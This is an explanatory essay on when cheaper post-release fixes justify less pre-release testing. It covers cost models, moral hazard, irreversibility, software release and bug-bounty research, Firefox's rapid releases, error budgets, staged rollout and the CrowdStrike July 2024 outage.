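# When Cheaper Post-Release Fixes Justify Less Pre-Release Testing

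## How cheaper fixes change the right amount of testing

Pre-release testing looks for faults and dangers in a product before it reaches users. It requires staff and equipment, and it delays the product's revenue and its benefits to users. Testing never finds everything, so developers also make post-release fixes, which include patching the product, adding a safeguard, restricting who can use it, withdrawing it, or returning to an earlier version (a rollback). The cost of these fixes varies enormously. A carmaker with a faulty brake has to bring every car back to a workshop, while a company that runs a program on its own servers can often change it for all users in an afternoon.

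A developer that can repair its product cheaply has a sound reason to test less, because each missed fault costs less. How much less it should test depends on who is harmed before the fix arrives and whether the fix ends the harm. Economists have studied both questions for decades, mostly in insurance, road safety and forest clearing. A small model can connect their results to the decision to release a product.

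### The release decision

Take a product with N faults in it when testing starts. Suppose that testers find a constant proportion λ of the remaining faults per week, so that N·exp(−λT) faults are left after T weeks. Each week of testing costs c, which covers both wages and the income the developer loses by selling later. Each fault still present at release costs w. The total cost is

cT + w·N·exp(−λT)

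and the developer should keep testing for as long as another week saves more than c. At the margin a week removes λN·exp(−λT) faults, each worth w, and setting that saving equal to c gives the best length of testing:

T = (1/λ)·ln(λNw/c)

If w is so low that λNw is smaller than c, no testing pays at all.

As an invented example, let N be 100 and λ be 0.1, so that testers find a little under a tenth of the remaining faults each week. Let c be 20, with all money in thousands of dollars. If a leftover fault costs 20, the best plan is 23.0 weeks of testing. The product ships with 10 faults, and the total cost is 660, made up of 460 for testing and 200 for repairs. Suppose a better update system cuts the cost of a leftover fault to 5. The best plan is then 9.2 weeks of testing, the product ships with 40 faults, and the total cost falls to 383. A developer that still tested for 23.0 weeks would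 also save on repairs, but its total cost would be about 510, because it would be paying testers to find faults that it could fix for less after release.

If the developer bears all of these costs, its saving is also society's saving. The cut in testing is then an efficient adjustment, meaning that it lowers total cost when everyone's harm is counted, even though the product has four times as many bugs as before.

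Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker set out the distinction behind this trade-off in 1972. *Prevention and Precaution*, a survey of the field by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, defines self-protection as spending that makes a loss less probable, and self-insurance as spending that makes the loss smaller if it happens. Careful wiring, for example, is self-protection against fire, while sprinklers are self-insurance. Pre-release testing is self-protection because it reduces the number of faults that reach anyone, and the capacity to fix faults later is self-insurance. In the model the two are substitutes, so the cheaper it is to limit the damage from a fault, the less it is worth spending to prevent one.

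Among other simplifications, the model treats all faults as equal and assumes that the developer knows roughly how many there are. Published models of software release relax several of its assumptions. The model also shows that a shorter testing period does not necessarily mean less care. If automation doubles λ to 0.2 while a leftover fault still costs 20, the best testing period falls from 23.0 weeks to 15.0, and the number of faults at release falls from 10 to 5. Any claim that a developer has cut its testing therefore has to be based on effort and coverage as well as weeks.

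### When other people bear the harm

Suppose now that 20 and 5 are only the fix cost, which is what the developer spends to repair a fault after release. Each fault also does 15 of harm to users or bystanders before the repair. This is outside harm if the developer bears none of it through its price, reputation or legal liability.

The developer's calculation has not changed, so it still cuts testing from 23.0 weeks to 9.2. For society as a whole, the cost of a leftover fault has fallen only from 35 to 20, and the testing period that minimises total cost has fallen only from 28.6 weeks to 23.0. The cheaper fix therefore raises total cost from 810 to 983, because the developer saves 277 while other people lose an extra 450. If the developer had kept testing for 23.0 weeks, total cost would have fallen to 660.

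A cheaper fix can still be a net gain when faults cause outside harm. With these numbers, the break-even point is about 9.2 of outside harm per fault. Below that, the developer tests too little, but the saving on repairs exceeds the extra harm.

The reason a fix is cheap also matters. A repair that costs less because it happens sooner may also spare users some harm. If outside harm per fault falls in the same proportion as the fix cost, from 15 to 3.75, then society's best testing period shrinks by about 14 weeks, exactly as much as the developer's does, and total cost drops from 810 to 533. The developer still tests too little, as it did before, but it cuts testing by the right amount. Cutting testing is dangerous when the fix is cheap for the developer but does nothing for the people the fault has already hurt.

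### What counts as moral hazard

Moral hazard describes only some harmful cuts in testing. This narrower meaning is more useful than applying the term to all of them, because it points to a particular remedy.

The phrase "moral hazard" comes from the insurance trade, where it described policyholders who took less care of their property once it was insured. Kenneth Arrow brought the problem into economics in a 1963 article on medical care. According to *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for health economics, Arrow had considered why markets did not offer complete insurance, and Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that complete insurance might not be desirable. Pauly (1968), in *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, argued that a patient with full cover asks for care as if it were free, and the cost of the extra care falls on everyone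 else who buys the policy. He insisted that this was a matter "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Similarly, a developer can cut testing for ordinary commercial reasons, without bad faith, and the result can still be moral hazard.

The problem is hard because nobody else can see the care being taken. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced moral hazard to actions that change the odds of the outcome but that a contract cannot reward or punish, because one party takes them privately. One of his examples is close to software maintenance. A repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks, but the owner sees only the breakdown. If the owner could watch him work, the best contract would pay a fixed sum for a set level of effort. Otherwise, pay has to depend on how long the machine runs. This exposes the repairman to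 bad luck, and because he dislikes risk, the owner ties pay to running time only in part. In Holmstrom's worked case, the best available contract gets half the effort the repairman would put in if the owner could watch him. Holmstrom also proved that any additional information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

Moral hazard can arise without a formal insurance policy. Arnott and Stiglitz write in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation* that it arises with insurance "explicit or implicit", and a sale that leaves the buyer to absorb the damage from faults implicitly insures the seller. In another paper, Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) treat the lack of observation as essential. The usual results on market efficiency can still hold where others can observe efforts to prevent accidents. Strictly, moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part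 of the loss and cannot fully observe or price the care taken.

Holmstrom mentions in passing that the problem can be avoided when the person taking the action is indifferent to risk, since that person can bear the whole outcome. This point seems to me to deserve more attention here.

A large company facing modest losses is close to that position. It does not need its users to insure it, so leaving them with the harm makes the company less careful without any risk-sharing benefit to offset this. A loss larger than the company's assets is different, because no contract can make a firm pay more than it has.

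Several other situations look like moral hazard from outside. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the developer publishes its test records in a form anyone can understand. If buyers did not know about the faults before, they now learn that the product has 40, each of which will cost them 15, so they will pay 600 less for it. The developer now bears the harm through the lower price, and its own best choice becomes 23.0 weeks of testing. In this case the problem was moral hazard, and letting buyers see the test records solves it.

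Faults can also hurt people who never bought the product, such as someone whose records leak from a firm she has never dealt with. Publishing the test records does not help her, because she pays no price that could fall if the records showed poor testing. Correcting this externality requires a way to charge the developer for the harm, such as liability law.

Buyers may also have known about the faults from the start and accepted them in return for a discount, as people do with an early trial version. The developer has then already paid for the harm through the lower price, and a short testing period may suit both sides. This defence works only if the buyers understood the risk, and it doesn't cover harm to anyone else.

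### Harm that outlasts the fix

Irreversible harm is harm that remains after the developer has fixed the fault. A patch can close the hole a thief used to steal medical records, but it cannot make the records secret again. If this harm is 200 per fault instead of 15, and is counted in full, a leftover fault costs 220 with the expensive fix and 205 with the cheap one. Switching to the cheap fix then shortens the best testing period from 47.0 weeks to 46.3.

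| Harm per fault beyond the fix cost | Best testing when a fix costs 20 | Best testing when a fix costs 5 | Justified cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 weeks | 9.2 weeks | about 14 weeks |
| 15 | 28.6 weeks | 23.0 weeks | 5.6 weeks |
| 200 | 47.0 weeks | 46.3 weeks | 0.7 weeks |

A developer that considers only its own repair costs cuts about 14 weeks of testing in every row. In the last row, this cut raises total cost from about 2,660 to about 8,380.

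The figure of 200 is hard to settle because money cannot replace some losses. Cook and Graham treat irreplaceable goods separately for this reason in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*. Any single number for a death or a lost secret is open to dispute, but the dispute affects the size of the justified cut less than one might expect, because raising the 200 only brings the cut closer to zero.

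A firm that paid the full 200 itself would also choose 46.3 weeks, so irreversibility is a reason for caution in its own right. The model treats release as a single choice, so it leaves out a further reason for caution, which is that the developer might learn something by waiting.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects whose environmental costs are uncertain, and found that in important cases the uncertainty itself is a reason to restrict the activity somewhat. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument in a two-period model that applies easily to an irreversible release. Suppose releasing now brings a sure benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, the product turns out well with probability 0.8 and brings another 100, or turns out badly with probability 0.2 and costs 200. Releasing now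 is worth 10 + 80 − 40 = 50 on average. If a year of study would reveal which outcome to expect, waiting is worth 80 on average, because the developer would then release the product only if the outcome is good.

Waiting a year comes out 30 ahead, though a planner who ignored the coming information would expect it to lose 10. Arrow and Fisher called this difference of 40 quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until the information arrives. Immediate release would still be right, despite being permanent, if the first year's benefit were more than 40, and Fisher and Hanemann quote the 1974 article to the same effect.

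The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that the argument for delay requires uncertainty, a decision that is hard to reverse, and a real prospect of learning something in the meantime. Without that prospect, delay gains nothing. There is still little evidence on how large the effect is. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. For release decisions, this suggests counting outside harm correctly before refining the value of delay, because the former may well matter more.

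Developers can reasonably object to waiting because some faults show up only in use. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for going ahead to some extent is stronger when nothing else can produce the information. Their example is drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. They doubt that this is usual with environmental damage, where separate research can normally answer the question. They also point out that the case depends heavily on how much one has to do before learning anything, and a few wells may be enough. The equivalent for a product is staged release, in which the developer starts with a small group and widens access as evidence comes in. The need to learn from use supports a small release first, and a full release only if the developer would learn too little from a small one.

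### Seat belts and risk compensation

A cheaper fix protects the developer, and people who are protected sometimes take more risk. This is called risk compensation, and the best-known dispute about it concerns cars. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1975 that seat belts encouraged more reckless driving by making a crash less dangerous for the driver. In the Chicago Booth interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant compared the number of people who died with an estimate of how many would have died without seat belts, and could find no benefit. Peltzman concluded that the change in driving had offset the protection, because extra deaths among people outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside.

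The case is relevant here because seat belts protect occupants but not pedestrians. A driver who goes faster because he is wearing a belt makes a reasonable trade if only his own safety counts, but he also endangers pedestrians. Similarly, a developer with a good patching system may reasonably ship more faults if it alone suffers from them, but patches don't undo the losses those faults cause users.

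Peltzman's finding of a complete offset has not held up well. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) contrasted it with several studies that had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his time-series equations and found them unstable. Robertson's *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to estimate that the federal standards prevented about 37,000 deaths in 1975–1978. Cars that met the standards were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, contrary to Peltzman's theory. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and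 Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) did find some, but the engineering benefits of the devices far outweighed it. Drivers probably compensated a little, but far from completely.

In the model, cheaper fixes don't lower the developer's expected repair bill. It is 200 whether 10 faults cost 20 each to fix or 40 faults cost 5 each, so the developer's whole gain comes from testing less. This follows from the assumption that testers find a constant proportion of the remaining faults each week. If the last faults are harder to find than the first, which seems more realistic, the rise in faults only partly offsets the saving on each fix. It is fairly safe to conclude that cheaper fixes lead to more faults at release, but the fourfold rise is not a forecast.

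### Competition as a rival explanation

Developers might also test less because a competitor is about to release something similar, even if fixes are as expensive as ever. In the model, competition raises c because each week of delay loses more sales. If the cost of a leftover fault stays at 20 and c rises from 20 to 80, the developer's best testing period falls from 23.0 weeks to 9.2 and the faults at release rise from 10 to 40, the same figures that the cheaper fix produced. The formula contains only the ratio of w to c, so dividing w by four has the same effect on testing as multiplying c by four. The length of testing alone is therefore not enough to tell which of them happened.

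The two explanations imply different things about whether the cut was a good one. If a week's delay really costs the world 80, for example because patients go without a useful drug, then 9.2 weeks of testing is right. But a sale lost to a rival is mostly a transfer, because the customer still gets a product and the rival gets the money. If 60 of the 80 is such a transfer, the true cost of a week is still 20, and the shorter testing period raises total cost from 660 to 983, even though the developer pays for every fault itself. Competition can therefore produce too little testing even without moral hazard or harm to outsiders from the faults.

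Other evidence is needed to tell whether a developer tests less because fixes are cheaper or because of competitive pressure. One could compare products that face the same rivals but differ in how easily the developer can fix them, or check whether testing shrank when the update system improved or when a competitor announced a launch date. Developers sometimes state the reason explicitly in internal documents. Often both causes will contribute, and cheap fixes may make giving in to competitive pressure tolerable.

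### Questions to put to each case

Whether a cut in testing was efficient depends first on who bore the harm. The developer bore it to the extent that it paid refunds or legal claims, lost customers, or had to discount its prices. It also matters whether the people hurt were buyers who could have known about the risk or outsiders who could not have refused it.

The right amount of testing also depends on whether the harm could be undone. Even if a service is restored within hours, some of its users may still be affected by the failure.

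The expected cost of a leftover fault also depends on how often the fix fails. Suppose the new fix costs 5 but fails one time in ten, and each failure leaves a loss of 200. The expected cost is then 25, higher than the 20 of an old fix that always worked, so the right amount of testing rises from 23.0 weeks to 25.3.

The last question is whether cheap fixes caused the cut in testing. The developer may have cut testing because it was racing a rival, or it may have tested as much as before and still missed the fault. In the second case, the episode is evidence about the limits of testing more than about incentives.

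## Software that can be patched: models and evidence on early release

Software comes closer than most products to the favourable case in the basic model. A firm can write a correction once and send it to every customer over the internet, and many faults do nothing worse than crash a program. The basic model also assumed that testing ends at release, but software testers can now go on looking for faults while customers use the product, and the firm can send out patches for the faults they find. This strengthens the case for releasing early, and in some models it also leaves customers better off.

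### Testing that continues after release

Older models of software release assumed that testing stops when the product ships. Jiang and Sarkar dropped this assumption in 2003 and used a numerical example to show that a firm could save a good deal by continuing to test after release. Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, then proved the result for a broader model, in which testing can also start before the programmers have finished.

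Their model has three dates that the firm can choose. Testing starts at P, the product goes on sale at R, and testing ends at S. The number of faults at any time t is n(t). Testers find a proportion λ of the remaining faults per period, as in the basic model, and after release users find a further proportion ρ. Roy and Bagchi expect ρ to be smaller than λ because users are less efficient at finding bugs than professionals. The firm's total cost is

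E = E_d + v(S − P) + [ρ/(λ + ρ)]·w·[n(R) − n(S)] + w·n(S) + g(R)

E_d is the cost of writing the software, which is fixed in the model. The second term is the cost of testing, at v per period. The third covers faults found between release and the end of testing. Users find a share ρ/(λ + ρ) of these, and each fault they find costs the firm w. Testers find the rest, and their wages are already in the second term. The fourth term adds w for every fault still in the product when testing ends, on the assumption that users will eventually run into it. g(R) is the business the firm loses by releasing late, which grows faster the longer the delay.

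Minimising this cost gives two conditions:

n(S) = v/(λw)

g′(R) = [λρ/(λ + ρ)]·w·[n(R) − n(S)]

Under the first condition, the firm should stop testing when another period would find only enough faults to cover that period's cost. The second condition sets the release date. Its left side is the cost of delaying release by one more period, and its right side is the saving from letting testers find faults before users do. Since delay always costs something, n(R) must be larger than n(S), so the firm should release while there are still faults worth looking for.

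A week of testing before release costs wages and lost sales, which the basic model combined in the single figure c. After release, a week of testing costs only wages, so some tests are worth running then even though they don't justify delaying the release.

Roy and Bagchi's worked example starts with 1,000 faults at the end of development. Each period, testers find about 10% of the remaining faults and users find about 4%. Testers cost 50 per period, and each fault found in use costs the firm 20. The release dates and total costs below are theirs, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

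| | Testing stops at release | Testing continues after release |
|---|---|---|
| Release, in periods after development ends | 18.6 | 11.7 |
| End of testing | 18.6 | 29.7 |
| Faults at release | 155 | 311 |
| Faults left for users to find | 155 | 107 |
| Cost of testing | 931 | 1,484 |
| Cost of faults | 3,107 | 2,134 |
| Cost of delay | 2,427 | 955 |
| Total cost | 6,465 | 4,573 |

The product ships about seven periods earlier with twice as many faults, but users run into fewer faults because testers find 204 after release. Early release therefore reduces harm to users in this example, even though the firm considers only its own costs.

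The ability to send patches justifies the early release only if the firm keeps testing afterward. If it released after 11.7 periods and then stopped testing, it would leave all 311 faults for users, and its total cost would be about 7,760, which is more than if it had waited.

*Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* (Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob, 2012) reaches similar conclusions for software that a firm builds to order for a large organisation. When the firm keeps testing after release, the best release date is earlier and the expected cost is lower. The software has more undetected bugs at release, but it fails less often over its life. These findings also hold when the firm is unsure how much business it would lose by delaying release.

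Less reassuringly, they find that a firm with fewer testers after release should release earlier still. An early launch therefore doesn't guarantee a large support effort afterward, and a customer would need to ask about support separately.

Roy and Bagchi's first condition also helps distinguish cheaper fixes from competitive pressure as reasons for early release, a question the basic model left open. A rival's launch raises the cost of delay and brings the release date forward, but the cost of delay does not appear in the formula for n(S). A firm that is only racing a competitor should therefore still test until the same number of faults remains, while a firm whose fixes have become cheaper should both release earlier and stop testing with more faults left. In principle, an investigator could get some evidence of which reason applied from how long the firm kept testing after launch.

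### Whose losses the model counts

The cost w includes the repair, the patch and "the business loss suffered by the software company" when its reputation is damaged and customers leave. A customer's own loss counts only as far as it reduces the company's business. If a fault ruins a week of someone's work but she keeps buying the product because switching is too much trouble, the model does not count her loss.

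Roy and Bagchi list the costs to users, including maintenance fees, the trouble and lost clientele that bugs cause, and the income lost when the product arrives late. Adding these to the firm's costs and minimising the total would change the best dates, but they leave this "interesting but difficult exercise" to others. It isn't obvious which way the release date would move, because users would like both fewer bugs and an earlier release. People who don't use the software gain nothing directly from having it sooner, so counting their losses would favour more testing.

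Roy and Bagchi's example allows a rough check on how much this omission matters. Suppose a better patching system cuts w from 20 to 15. The firm releases 1.6 periods earlier, and the number of faults left for users rises from 107 to 128. By their formulas, the firm saves about 580. The change is still a net gain as long as each extra fault does less than about 28 of harm that the firm doesn't pay for, which is nearly twice what the firm loses per fault. That seems a comfortable margin for ordinary crashes and display errors, but it would not be enough for a fault that exposes customers' bank details.

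Several of the model's simplifications favour early release. It treats the cost of patching as negligible and assumes that a fault disappears as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a fault may affect thousands of customers before the first report arrives, and thousands more before they install the patch. Repairs can also introduce new faults. Roy and Bagchi show that their equations can account for this if the number of new faults is proportional to the number of repairs. If one repair in five created a new fault, for example, λ would in effect fall from 0.10 to 0.08. They also suspect that a fix costs more once the testing team has disbanded, which would be a reason to keep the team together longer.

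The model also leaves out one advantage of early release, which is that users find faults that more testing would have missed. They run software on odd combinations of machines and do things that no tester thought of. The model treats them as slower testers, and every fault they find costs the firm the full w. August and Niculescu, in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, note that software producers increasingly rely on customers' error reports to find defects, and study how producers should time releases and set prices to make the most of those reports. Users provide this benefit, often without having agreed to, and the firm's accounts may show it more clearly than the cost to users.

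### Why a monopolist may release too late

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) model a software monopolist. In their model, the monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, even though its customers have nowhere else to go.

The more customers a firm has, the more reason it has to release early and invest in patches, because writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand people need it or a million, and sending out another copy costs almost nothing. A monopolist keeps its price high and so sells to fewer people than would be ideal. With fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of patching, it relies more on testing before release.

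Suppose a patching team costs $1 million and would save each customer $5 worth of trouble. If the monopolist sells 100,000 copies, the team's work is worth only $500,000, and the firm is better off finding the faults before release. Making another copy costs almost nothing, so society would gain if 300,000 people had the product. The patching team would then be worth $1.5 million, and releasing earlier with more bugs would be the better plan.

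Unlike a software company, a carmaker has no extra reason to release early and fix later when its market is larger, because if it sells twice as many cars, it has twice as many to repair. In Arora, Caulkins and Telang's comparison, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a physical-goods monopolist with similar costs, but invests more in support afterwards.

The 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* also considers two competing firms. The firm whose product offers customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and get better support later. If a monopolist would release too late, some of the pressure to release before a rival may therefore improve the timing.

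How far one can rely on the monopoly result depends on whose losses count towards the social optimum. Customers in this argument get earlier use and better support in return for the bugs, and a firm that wants to sell to them has to consider both the bugs and the benefits. If the software's faults let criminals take over customers' computers and use them to attack a hospital that never bought it, the hospital's losses would have to count as well, even though it got none of the benefits. With enough of this kind of harm, the monopolist's release would be too early. The result is a good answer to the claim that buggy software is always a sign of carelessness, but it doesn't settle whether any particular release was careless.

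### Hosted software

A company that hosts software that customers use over the internet deals with many of the consequences of a fault itself. Its engineers have to restore the service when it fails, whereas customers who run the same software on their own machines do much of that work themselves. If the firm's share of the harm were all that mattered, the hosted version should get more testing.

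*Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) models a company that hosts its software and one whose customers run the software themselves. In the model, the hosting company does best by releasing earlier and with more defects, even though it bears a larger share of the cost of defects. It also patches a smaller proportion of them and makes more profit.

One possible explanation is that hosting raises the company's cost of delay as well as its cost per fault. Customers who no longer have to run the software may pay more for it, or more of them may sign up, so each week of delay costs the company more. The basic model can produce this result. If hosting doubles the company's cost per leftover fault from 20 to 40, but raises the cost of a week's delay from 20 to 80, the best testing period falls from 23.0 weeks to 16.1 and the number of faults at release doubles to 20.

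Hosting software makes a company pay for the harm its faults cause, but it also changes the rest of the business, and those changes can outweigh the extra cost of faults. If a company tests less when it hosts, that therefore doesn't show that paying for harm leads it to test less.

In *Patching the Cloud*, hosted software has more defects left after patching than software that customers run themselves, but the number can still be lower than is socially efficient. The extra defects therefore don't show that the hosting company takes too little care, and a bug count is weak evidence of whether a release was too early. The finding about patching is still a useful caution, because a hosting company that can change its software whenever it likes may find that many faults are not worth fixing.

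### Paying outsiders to find security flaws

Security flaws are a harder case than ordinary bugs because some people search for them to exploit them. A firm that leaves such a flaw in its product needs to find it before they do. Many firms therefore run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers who report flaws privately.

In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) modelled how these programmes affect release dates. The firm first announces its release date and the bounty it will pay. Ethical and malicious hackers then decide how hard to search, and only the first to find a severe flaw gains anything. If an ethical hacker finds it first, the firm pays the bounty. If a malicious hacker does, the firm bears the full cost of a breach, including repairs, legal costs and lost customers.

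Suppose a breach would cost a firm 1,000, and malicious and ethical hackers are equally likely to find a leftover flaw first. The flaw then costs the firm 500 on average. If a bounty of 200 makes ethical hackers search harder and raises their chance of finding it first to 70%, the average cost falls to 440 (300 for breaches and 140 for bounties). These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a bounty programme saves money by replacing some large losses with smaller payments. Since a leftover flaw now costs less, the firm has less reason to delay release. Gal-Or and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, a firm with a workable bounty programme releases earlier than it would without one.

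Adding researchers does not always help, because each one lowers the others' chance of winning the bounty and so reduces their effort. When the firm can choose whom to invite, the paper's formula gives about five expert researchers for every ten attackers.

Gal-Or and colleagues present the result about earlier release as a property of their model, and they regard bug bounties as an addition to strong internal testing rather than a substitute for it. A bug report is useful only if the firm can check it, write a fix and deploy the fix safely. When they allow for slow patching, the advantage of releasing earlier can disappear. The advantage is also smaller if the firm loses little by waiting. AI tools can speed up the writing of patches, but they can also flood the firm with poor or duplicate reports that someone has to read.

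The earlier release is also hard to call efficient because the model maximises the firm's profit. According to the paper, a study of social welfare would have to include what users lose while a flaw remains secret. Bounty rules usually require secrecy until the firm has a fix. This keeps the flaw from some attackers, but users don't learn that they are exposed and can't take precautions. They also find it harder to judge how much care the firm took before release, which is one of the conditions for moral hazard.

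### Firefox's move to six-week releases

The models show what a sensible firm could do, and the web browser Firefox offers some evidence of what happened when a firm sped up its releases. In 2011 its developer, Mozilla, went from releasing a major version about once a year to one every six weeks.

Foutse Khomh and colleagues (2012), in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, compared versions of Mozilla's browser from before and after its move to a faster release schedule. They measured how often the browser crashed, how long it typically ran before crashing, and what proportion of bugs appeared after release. Under the faster schedule, users did not experience significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster. However, the newer versions crashed sooner after the user started them.

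In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mika Mäntylä and colleagues (2013) examined how the testing itself had changed. They analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 system tests, most of them manual, from 2006 to 2012, covering five major releases under the old schedule and nine under the new one. They checked their interpretation with a Mozilla test engineer. Testers ran the whole set of tests for each release under the old schedule, but under the new one they ran a narrower selection and looked more deeply at the riskiest features and recent changes. Mozilla also found it harder to maintain a large community of volunteer testers, so it hired more contractors.

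A release with six weeks of changes contains fewer new faults than one with a year's worth, so a developer can run a narrower set of tests on it without necessarily being less careful. In the basic model, halving the initial number of faults shortens the best testing period by about 7 weeks, and the product still ships with the same number of faults. Mozilla's decision to concentrate its tests on recent changes is consistent with this kind of adjustment.

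The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one product, and other things changed at the same time. Google's Chrome browser was already on a six-week schedule and was taking users from Firefox, so competition may explain Firefox's new schedule just as well as cheap updates do. Users can also recover from a crash by restarting the program, so a study of crashes is limited evidence about rare security flaws, which might cause financial losses that users discover months later.

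### Error budgets

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers about how the company runs its services, describes a way to manage this trade-off. The team responsible for a service first agrees on how reliable the service should be. The amount of failure this permits is called the error budget. Developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains. If failures use it up, releases stop while the team works on testing and reliability.

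A service that should be available 99.9% of the time can be down for 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month, which is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes. If a faulty release takes the service down for half an hour, 13.2 minutes of allowed downtime remain for the rest of the month.

If the budget allows 43.2 minutes of downtime a month and restoring the service after a bad release takes 30 minutes, the team can have one such release a month. If a rollback takes 5 minutes, it can have eight. The team may reasonably respond to faster rollbacks by testing less and letting more faults through, but users will still have no more than 43.2 minutes of downtime if the team keeps to its budget. This limit on what users experience is the main difference from the case of the driver who goes faster because he wears a seat belt.

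This protection depends on what the error budget measures, and Google sets the target itself. A budget that counts minutes of downtime won't register a release that exposes private files without causing an outage. Downtime also harms some users more than others. Ten minutes may be a nuisance to most users but very expensive for a shop on its busiest day.

### How staged release limits harm

Staged release makes an error budget last longer. If a new version fails for half an hour while only 1% of users have it, and the team weights failures by the share of users affected, the failure uses 0.3 minutes of the budget.

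Suppose a new version of a product with a million users has a fault that makes one user in 1,000 lose some work each day. The developer needs 20 reports to recognise the problem, every affected user sends one, and a rollback takes six hours. If everyone has the new version, 1,000 users a day lose work. The 20 reports arrive within half an hour, but another 250 users lose work before the rollback is complete, for a total of 270. If only 1% of users have the new version, the 20 reports take two days to arrive, and two or three more people lose work during the rollback. The total falls from 270 to about 23, but the other 99% of users wait two days longer for the new version.

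Both plans harm 20 people before the developer recognises the problem. Staging prevents harm mostly during the six-hour rollback, when it exposes far fewer people than a full release. If the developer could roll back the release in five minutes, a full release would harm only about 24 people, and staging would make little difference for a fault like this one.

Staging matters much more when a fault takes effect immediately. If an update crashes every machine that installs it, a full release could disable a large part of the million machines before anyone can react, however good the rollback is. A first stage of 1% limits the damage to 10,000 machines. CrowdStrike, a security company, released a faulty update in July 2024 without staging it.

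The first group has to resemble the users who come later. Developers often start with their own staff or with volunteers, who tend to have newer machines and know how to work around a problem. Such a group may not report a fault that affects only old computers in hospitals.

Rare faults are even harder to catch in a trial. If a fault affects one user in 10 million per day, a product with a million users will have a case about every ten days. A trial with 1% of those users would take nearly three years, on average, to produce one. A trial can also miss slow harm, because a user whose data leaked on the first day may not find out until long after everyone has the new version. The harm may also fall on people who don't use the product, and they may not know that a trial is under way or where to report the damage.

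## CrowdStrike, July 2024: a fast update that failed on customers' machines

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that companies install on their computers to detect and block attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and it withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Withdrawing the update was quick and cheap for CrowdStrike, but its customers spent days repairing their machines.

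### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor, the part of Falcon that runs on a customer's computer. One is to release a new version of the sensor, which contains new code. CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on the new version, then releases it to its own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

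The other kind of update, Rapid Response Content, consists of rules describing suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike designed it to keep up with attackers, and in July 2024 was still releasing it without a staged rollout. A program called the Content Validator checked each file. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that CrowdStrike relied on this check instead of testing how the updates behaved on real machines. Customers could choose to stay a version behind on the sensor, but that did not let them hold back new rules.

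CrowdStrike had some reason to treat the rules more lightly. They are data rather than code, and the company had designed the sensor to handle faulty rules without crashing. It also puts each new version of the Windows sensor through Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests use the rules available at the time, and CrowdStrike can send out new ones later.

### The missing twenty-first value

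In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks through named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of the new rules had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

For months this made no difference. A wildcard in a rule's field matches any value, so the sensor does not need to look the value up. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the four rules it sent to customers in March and April.

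On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The Content Validator passed that rule because its checks were also based on the sensor supplying 21 values. When Windows next notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory past the end of the list. This part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid read of this kind crashes the whole computer.

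CrowdStrike said it had trusted the new rules because of a stress test in March, the Content Validator's checks, and the success of the earlier rules. None of these had made the sensor read the missing value, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. But a single test machine running the new file would very probably have crashed.

### Why withdrawal did not restore the machines

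CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Machines that first connected after that were safe, but the withdrawal did little for those that had already crashed. The sensor saves its rules on the computer's disk, and its kernel driver loads early when the computer starts, so a crashed machine could restart, load the same faulty file and crash again.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported that more than 8 million Windows systems were caught in such loops. A machine that keeps crashing may never stay on long enough to download a correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explained that someone had to apply CrowdStrike's workaround by hand on each computer, unless the organisation's administrators could automate it.

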